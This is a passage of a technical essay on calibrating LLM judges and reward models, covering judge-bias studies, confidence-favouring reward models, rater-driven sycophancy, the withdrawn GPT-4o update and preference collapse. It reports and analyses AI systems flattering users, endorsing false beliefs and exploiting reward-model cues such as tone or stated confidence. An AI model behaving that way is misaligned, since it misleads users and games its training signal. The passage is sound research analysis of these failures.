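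Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for the scores of 0.4 and 0.5 above. *Isotonic Layer* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, warns that its step-shaped output makes rankings coarser. This hurts only if the lost ranking was right. Suppose a judge gives half the answers 0.6 and the other half 0.8, but 70 percent of the first half are correct and only 50 percent of the second. Best-of-2 by the raw scores succeeds 55 percent of the time. Isotonic regression gives all the answers 0.6, so best-of-2 picks at random and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Reversing the ranking would raise this to 65 percent, but isotonic regression can't do that because it assumes that the chance of being correct never decreases as the raw score rises. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) lists this assumption as a weakness of both Platt scaling and isotonic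 regression.

When a judge compares two answers, recalibration can change the verdict. Suppose S is the judge's probability that the first answer wins, and first answers scored 0.55 win only 45 percent of the time because the judge favours the first position. Platt scaling can use its constant b to move 0.55 to 0.45, turning a narrow win for the first answer into a narrow loss. This works because S always refers to the first answer, so the position bias is a uniform shift. The constant can't remove a preference for longer answers, because the longer answer can be in either position. Temperature scaling has no constant, so it leaves every verdict unchanged.

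The effect of recalibration on the KL-regularized optimum depends on which number serves as the reward. If it is the raw reward r, temperature scaling has the same effect as multiplying β by T. At β = 0.1, if the scores were divided by 2, the flaw described in the first section would appear in 11 percent of answers instead of 60. But this would weaken the pull toward good answers just as much, and a developer could reach the same policy by tuning β without recalibrating. In GRPO without a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation cancels T.

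Corrections to the average score have even less effect on training. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge's marks averaged 3.02 where human marks averaged 3.78. Four correction methods all brought the average within 0.08 of the human one, with as few as 100 human-marked answers. The paper notes that giving every answer the human average would have done as well, and a policy could learn nothing from identical marks. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three language models marked diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. Isotonic regression removed the average difference by construction, but it also compressed the range, because it raised all the marks while the maximum stayed at 5. The higher average would not affect a policy trained on the adjusted marks, but the narrower gaps between marks would act like a larger β.

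### Changing the pull toward a feature

Rescaling scores nonlinearly can reverse the sign of the covariance between score and length, as squaring a calibrated judge's scores did in an earlier example. Recalibration can also reverse it. The table shows a judge that gives each of three scores equally often.

| Raw score | Long answers | Correct | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 20% | 0.20 |
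| 0.5 | 30% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 75% | 0.75 |

The covariance with length is +0.013 for the raw scores and −0.003 for the recalibrated ones, so recalibration turns a push toward long answers into a weak push toward short ones. If long and short answers with the same score are equally likely to be correct, −0.003 is the right value and recalibration has corrected the direction. But if long answers are correct 10 percentage points more often than short ones at every score, the right value is +0.02, and recalibration has reversed a push that was in the right direction. The table and the reliability diagram would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the fit which case holds.

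Often a reversal isn't possible. If the share of long answers rises with the score all the way up the scale, every increasing function of the score also has a positive covariance with length. As in the earlier argument about pairs, the higher-scoring answer tends to be the longer one, and an increasing function doesn't change which answer scores higher. The judge of the 200 answers meets this condition, since 40 percent of answers are long at the lower score and 60 percent at the higher. It is already calibrated, so a perfect fit would return its scores unchanged. Its covariance with length would stay at +0.01, when the right value is −0.11.

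The same limit applies to differences between prompts. The judge that scored polished answers 0.66 and plain ones 0.34 was already calibrated over all prompts, so fitting one function to all of them would not change its scores. *Isotonic Layer* makes a similar point about recommendations, where biases vary with context and a single global function doesn't handle them. For language-model judges, *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* compared global calibration methods with its own correction, which also uses the content of the answers. Its correction left less error in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

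### Judges that return calibrated probabilities

If calibration protected against bias in practice, one would expect to see that protection in typed decision models. These models return a probability for each allowed answer to a question in a single pass, without generating text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose, and the maker of one of them, Jev, advertises its probabilities as calibrated. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models in October 2026 and compared them with seven ordinary language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026.

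Nine of the tests followed CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, and the researchers added three more. Each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers recorded a judge's verdict, then changed something that shouldn't matter and asked the judge again. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one, rewrote one in an emotional tone, added an invented citation, claimed that most people preferred one, or attributed one to a famous model.

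CALM puts most cues on the worse answer. This detects a judge that rewards the cue but misses one that punishes it, because penalizing the worse answer for the cue only makes the correct verdict more likely. Lukassen and colleagues therefore put citations and padding on the better answer too, and tested emotional tones on both answers.

Some judges also change their verdicts when they receive exactly the same prompt twice. The study's measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change on plain repetition. A judge counted as biased in a test if the whole 95 percent confidence interval of its excess lay above 5 in 100. (In one test, which broke the reasoning of the better answer, the verdict should change, so there the researchers counted the verdicts that stayed.)

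Every typed decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and position and emotional tone biased all eight models. Tone had the strongest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Rewriting the worse answer the same way hardly changed accuracy, so a test that rewrote only the worse answer would have missed the problem. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised typical accuracy from 66 to 81 percent, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41 percent. The judge was avoiding the citation in both cases, so the rise isn't evidence of good judgment.

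The 2026 language-model judges reacted to tone even more strongly, falling from 97 to 30 percent. But they were hardly sensitive to position, and neither claimed majorities nor famous names biased any of them by the study's standard. Some of the sensitivity to claimed majorities seems to come from turning a language model into a decision model. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance when told what most people preferred, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27.

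Part of the fall from 99 to 42 percent may not be bias. Both answers in that test were correct and complete, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite can make an answer less clear, and a changed verdict may then be reasonable. The citations are also hard to interpret because they were invented and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The position test has neither, because swapping two answers doesn't change their content.

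### Calibration and bias in the same models

The table compares calibration with the average excess over the twelve tests. Lukassen and colleagues measured the ECE on the unchanged prompts, separately for varied user questions and for questions with a definite answer. Consistency is the share of a model's verdicts on the varied questions that it repeated when given the same prompt again.

| Model | ECE, varied questions | ECE, definite answers | Consistency | Mean excess per 100 |
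|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 99.8% | 11.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.07 | 0.05 | 100% | 11.2 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 98.2% | 10.9 |
| Tev1 4B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Kev 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 100% | 13.4 |
| Clef | 0.18 | 0.02 | 100% | 11.8 |
| Clef Flash | 0.21 | 0.07 | 100% | 10.6 |
| Solar Decide | 0.25 | 0.03 | 90.5% | 7.8 |

D1 was the best calibrated on the varied questions and Solar the worst, yet D1 changed more verdicts in response to irrelevant cues. Choosing Solar for this reason would be a mistake, because it was 90 percent sure on average but right only 67 percent of the time, and it changed about one verdict in ten even when the prompt stayed the same. This inconsistency also lowers Solar's measured excess, because a random change sometimes undoes a change that the cue caused. If the two kinds of change are independent, Solar's true excess is at most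 about 9.6, which is still below D1's. The inconsistency also left seven of Solar's twelve tests unclear.

Across the eight models, the rank correlations of ECE and Brier score with mean excess ranged from −0.36 to 0.40, and their sign depended on the question set. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.7 wouldn't be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out that better calibrated judges tend to be somewhat less biased. It does show that a model can have a low ECE and still be easy to sway.

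Temperature scaling could bring Solar's confidence much closer to its accuracy. But it never moves a probability across 0.5, so it would leave Solar's verdicts unchanged, both with and without each cue, and Solar's excess would stay at 7.8.

### Shifts that flip no verdict

A cue can affect training more than a count of changed verdicts suggests. In the tests of position, tone, claimed majorities and citations on the worse answer, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19 to 24 percent of prompts. The verdict changed about as often. Repeating a prompt moved the typical model's probability by only 0.003, so noise can't explain these shifts.

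Such a shift is harmless to someone who only wants to know which answer is better, but not when the probability is used as a reward. Suppose a training run rewards each answer with the probability that it beats a fixed rival, and a cue raises that probability from 0.7 to 0.8. The answer is the likely winner either way, but at β = 0.1 the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of answers with the cue by exp(1), or 2.7, so a cue found in 5 percent of answers spreads to 12.5 percent. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would turn 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.60 and 0.67. This narrows the gap, but if the other answers in a GRPO group all score alike, an answer with the cue gets the same advantage as before.

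The policy also learns to avoid cues that lower the score. An emotional tone lowered an answer's probability by 0.27 for the typical model, and a citation on the better answer lowered that answer's probability by 0.17. If decision models also give lower scores to answers with real citations, a policy trained on those scores would learn to leave out its sources.

A high probability only partly protects a verdict from cues. Outside the two tests with the largest effects, cues flipped 30 percent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3 percent of those above 0.9. But adding an emotional tone to the better answer flipped about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and adding a citation to it flipped 14 percent. Lukassen and colleagues did not train a policy, so they did not test how far one would exploit these shifts.

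### An evaluator that states its confidence

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, June 2026) put a recalibrated judge into a feedback loop. The paper studied an agent that chooses among 11 strategies for answering, each with a weight that sets how often the agent uses it. In every round, the judge compares a language-model answer written with the chosen strategy to one written with a fixed baseline strategy. A win raises the chosen strategy's weight and a loss lowers it. Only these weights change, not the language models.

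Liu measured what he calls coupling, or how much training on one kind of task still affects an agent's weights after it trains on another. One agent trained on text tasks and then on visual tasks (described in words), and a second trained only on the visual tasks. The coupling is the distance between their final weights, divided by the size of the second agent's weights. It is zero if the earlier training had no effect on the final weights.

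In the calibrated version, the evaluator output the probability that the first answer was better, and the size of each update depended on this probability. About 31 percent of its judgments fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The standard method would have counted these as full wins or losses, but the calibrated version gave them almost no weight.

| Method | Coupling, text then visual | Coupling, visual then text |
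|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.924 | 1.580 |
| Standard, with equal steps for wins and losses | 0.868 | 1.024 |
| Calibrated | 0.744 | 0.806 |

Coupling fell by 20 and 49 percent. According to Liu, the rest remains because the evaluator has some high-confidence preferences, and even a perfectly calibrated evaluator would have preferences. This fits the argument so far, since recalibration leaves a confident preference for some style unchanged.

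Calibration's share of the drop is much less certain. The standard method raised a weight by 8 percent after a win but lowered it by only 4 percent after a loss. Making the two steps equal, without calibration, produced 72 percent of the drop in the visual-then-text condition and 31 percent in the other.

The calibrated version also replaced the update rule. The standard rule multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.08 after a win, while the new one adds at most 0.08. For a strategy with an equal share of the total, a fully certain win raises the weight from 0.091 to 0.098 under the standard rule and to 0.171 under the new one, before rescaling. Larger steps could let the second phase of training overwrite the first more quickly, which would lower the coupling even if the evaluator were no better calibrated. Isolating the effect of calibration would require running the new rule both with and without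 calibration.

Liu calibrated the evaluator by fitting an isotonic regression to its ten most recent pairs of stated confidence and outcome, which is few for a method that overfits easily. He doesn't say who decided the outcomes. If the evaluator did, the fit only made its stated confidence agree with its own verdicts. The paper doesn't report the calibration error before or after the fit, or any measure of whether the agent's answers improved.

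The experiment used only five random seeds, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The abstract and results name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model that answered and GLM5.2 as the evaluator, but the setup description names DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. The paper reports the reduction in coupling as 20 to 49 percent in some places and 23 to 31 percent in others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ignoring uncertain verdicts reduces the spread of an evaluator's preferences, and it provides little evidence about calibration itself.

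### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use the word "calibration" for a different kind of correction. They noticed that language models trained with human feedback overstate their confidence in their answers, and suspected that the reward models were the cause. To test this, they took about 3,000 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence score out of 10, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10).

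ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, picked the better answer in 92 percent of pairs when the answers had no confidence lines. When it compared two copies of the same answer, it preferred the copy with high confidence 97 percent of the time for good answers and 87 percent for bad ones. When the bad answer had high confidence and the good answer had low confidence, it chose the bad answer in 59 percent of pairs.

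This is a directional bias, because stating high confidence raises the reward for good and bad answers alike. A calibration test on the original pairs could not have revealed it, since those answers state no confidence. Temperature scaling couldn't repair it, because dividing all of ArmoRM's rewards by T would leave each of these percentages unchanged.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies for training with PPO. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence lines. Its loss is the average of

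−ln σ(r(good, high) − r(good, low)) − ln σ(r(bad, low) − r(bad, high))

which teaches the model to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The researchers applied this to a second reward model, based on Llama 3, with these results:

| Share of comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer preferred, no confidence stated | 83% | 82% |
| High confidence preferred, good answer | 97% | 64% |
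| High confidence preferred, bad answer | 94% | 38% |
| Bad answer with high confidence preferred to good answer with low | 52% | 31% |

PPO-M changed which of two answers gets the higher reward, which no recalibration could have done. Its loss also doesn't require the reward gap to match a success rate. PPO-M therefore addresses a directional bias, even though its name refers to calibrated reward modelling. Leng and colleagues don't report whether the reward model's own probabilities became more accurate.

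The reported expected calibration error (ECE) is for the policy, and compares its stated confidence with how often it is right. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, a Llama 3 policy that answered without written reasoning had an ECE of 0.22 after training with the original reward model and 0.12 after training with PPO-M. Its accuracy was about 77 percent both times, so the ECE improved because the policy stated its confidence more realistically. On school mathematics, again without written reasoning, the ECE was still 0.84 after PPO-M, and only 12 percent of the answers were correct.

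The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and then computes

reward = r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

where r is the bare answer's score, m is a running average of such scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1, an answer with a score of 3 earns 5 when the policy states full confidence and 1 when it states a confidence of 0. An answer with a score of −1 earns −3 with full confidence and 1 with a confidence of 0. (If the policy leaves out the confidence line, c counts as 0.5 and the reward is simply r.) On CommonsenseQA this brought the policy's ECE down to 0.05, again with about 77 percent accuracy.

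In PPO-C, the reward model never receives the confidence line, so it can't respond to it directly. But the reward formula is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in the stated confidence c, so a policy does best by stating full confidence when it expects its answer to score above average and 0 when it expects a below-average score. Stating 70 percent is never the best choice, even when it is accurate. At a stated confidence of 0, every answer earns exactly m, regardless of quality. The measured improvement came from one pass over about 20,000 prompts, only some of which asked for a confidence, and longer training could push the policy toward these extremes.

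## When the labels used for calibration are themselves skewed

Recalibration and PPO-M both depend on labelled answers. If the labels come from raters who favour flattery or length, a judge that predicts those labels perfectly will have the same bias.

To separate the judge's errors from the raters', let L be 1 if a rater approves of an answer and 0 otherwise, and keep Y for whether the answer is correct by the designer's standard. The error in the judge's gradient is then

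E[(S − Y) · g] = E[(S − L) · g] + E[(L − Y) · g]

If the judge is multiaccurate for g when tested against the raters' labels, the term with S − L is zero. The term with L − Y depends only on the raters, so improving the judge doesn't change it.

Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief and are therefore wrong. The other half correct the belief and are right 90 percent of the time. Raters approve of 70 percent of the agreeing answers and 50 percent of the corrections, and nothing else affects their approval. A judge that scores agreeing answers 0.7 and corrections 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and no grouping loss when tested against approval. With β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 88 percent. Approval rises from 60 to 68 percent, as expected from a calibrated score, but the share of correct answers falls from 45 to 11 percent.

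No test that compares scores with approvals can detect this. If the user's belief had been true, the same answers could have received the same scores and approvals, and every statistic computed from them would have been identical. Telling the two cases apart requires labels from another source, such as an expert or an answer key.

### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

A clear real example comes from medicine. Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and better coordinated care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need, and patients in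 the top 3 percent automatically qualified for the program.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the threshold for the program | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost within each race, so a multicalibration test for race would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, as shown by both their diagnoses and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Black patients also cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty and to differences in how patients and the health system interact. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

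Recalibrating the score to illness would not have changed who got into the program, because the patients would have stayed in the same order. The researchers instead trained three new models in the same way but on different labels. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
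|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones.

The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients above the threshold, comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. The figure measures the size of the disparity, and none of the retrained models came close to 46.5 percent.

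The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction. The manufacturer could improve the label because medical records contain better measures of need than cost, but for a language model's open-ended answers, human preference is often the best label available.

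### Raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy in a language model means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its origins in existing comparisons by human raters. According to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests the rater's own state while labelling as another source of skew.)

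Shapira and colleagues work out how such a preference affects the policy. They average the log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, over all such pairs of answers to a prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters and there is unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. When the difference is positive, weak optimization makes agreement more common.

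Counting wins can give the wrong sign for the reward difference between agreeing answers and corrections. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so servile that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average log odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so their average learned reward is lower than that of corrections.

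Strong optimization depends more on the highest rewards than on the average. For example, suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth gets 3. The corrections average 0.3, and with β = 2 the share of agreeing answers rises from 50 to 55 percent. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.5, it falls to 15 percent because the policy shifts toward the few corrections that get 3.

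Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-n selection to another model's answers, the selected answers became more sycophantic as n grew on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

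The best-of-n results support the predicted direction but don't establish what caused the reward gap. The instruction to agree may also have made the responses more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored that style higher. The experiment also measured reward models rather than raters, so some of the preference for agreement could be model error. Corrections received higher rewards on most prompts, so training on human preferences doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy.

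Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the example with approval rates of 70 and 50 percent, it would be 0.2. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the original, this method produces the one closest to the unpenalized optimum in KL divergence, but they did not train a policy this way. The method requires knowing which beliefs are false and a detector of agreement that the policy can't learn to fool.

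Lamparth and colleagues warned that a penalty can also shift the bias elsewhere. When they penalized length in a GRPO run, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every answer is known. So better labels must also cover the new policy's answers.

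Testing the policy's own calibration may not reveal sycophancy either. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Despite the paper's title, the model's expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak, since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three samples examined beforehand.

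### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

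Changing the weights alone can have this effect. For example, a primary signal might score flattering answers 0.3 lower than others, while a user-feedback signal scores them 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers an answer's combined score by 0.16, but with equal weights it raises the score by 0.05. Both signals could be perfectly calibrated to their own labels in either case.

The checks before launch did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward.

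Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people then reward agreement with their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

The episode is good evidence that user approval can diverge from what a developer wants, even in a product with extensive testing. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs ratings themselves, because the update also changed the handling of memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects in its account. OpenAI also gives no figures on how accurate or well calibrated the reward models were, so they may have overestimated how much users like agreement or predicted it exactly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback",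 which fits both explanations.

### When raters disagree with each other

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also points out that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Training can produce a policy that doesn't represent those preferences fairly, even if the labels do.

If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and a reward model that learns this gap is perfectly calibrated. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive what the KL-regularized optimum does with it:

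odds of A = starting odds of A × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

The table applies this to several cases. According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice.

| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at the start | Share of A, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split and β = 0.1 nearly eliminates the minority's answer. A policy that starts out favoring one answer may not reflect the raters at any common value of β.

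Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it preference collapse when a policy practically ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences exactly. Their main concern is a starting model that already favors one answer. When they drew two answers at random from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because a longer text is less probable as a whole. The majority's preference can then be the one that disappears, as the last row of the table shows.

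Both papers attribute the collapse to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports this second explanation for the pull toward the majority, because the pull weakens as β rises. But a higher β also keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so Xiao and colleagues are right that the penalty introduces a distortion.

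The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory lets the policy reproduce a 60/40 preference split whatever model it starts from. Because the bonus would also encourage gibberish, the practical version applies it only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model. Compared with standard training, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences by about 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. One of the Llama runs with β = 0.1 also produced answers almost twice as long.

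Slocum and colleagues weight the two effects of the KL penalty separately, using α for variety and β for closeness to the starting policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 10 percent A ends at 55 percent. In their experiments, quality declined when α was too high, so the best setting lay between standard training and exact proportionality. The 2026 paper divides each reward by the outcome's probability, which makes rare outcomes count for more.

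These remedies preserve the skew in raters' preferences along with the variety. If 60 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer, a policy that matches that split will flatter 60 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

A designer may also have good reasons to follow the majority. If each user gets one answer, always giving A pleases 60 percent of users, while giving A at random 60 percent of the time pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. The case for following the majority is stronger when the disagreement is noise. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If each rater has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that matches the raters is right 60 percent of the time, while the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is right 98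 percent of the time.

The same amplification is harmful on a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, because it hides views that many people hold. It can also hurt on hard problems that allow several attempts. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60 percent of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40 percent use another. A policy that always tries the more popular method will keep failing on a problem that needs the other one.

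One comparison per rater doesn't show whether a 60/40 split comes from random mistakes or from two groups with settled tastes. Asking the same raters again would help, since raters who choose at random with these odds repeat their choice only 52 percent of the time. But asking again doesn't expose a mistake that raters make consistently. If 60 percent of them reliably prefer the flattering answer, their choices look like settled taste, and training at β = 0.1 produces flattery 98 percent of the time.
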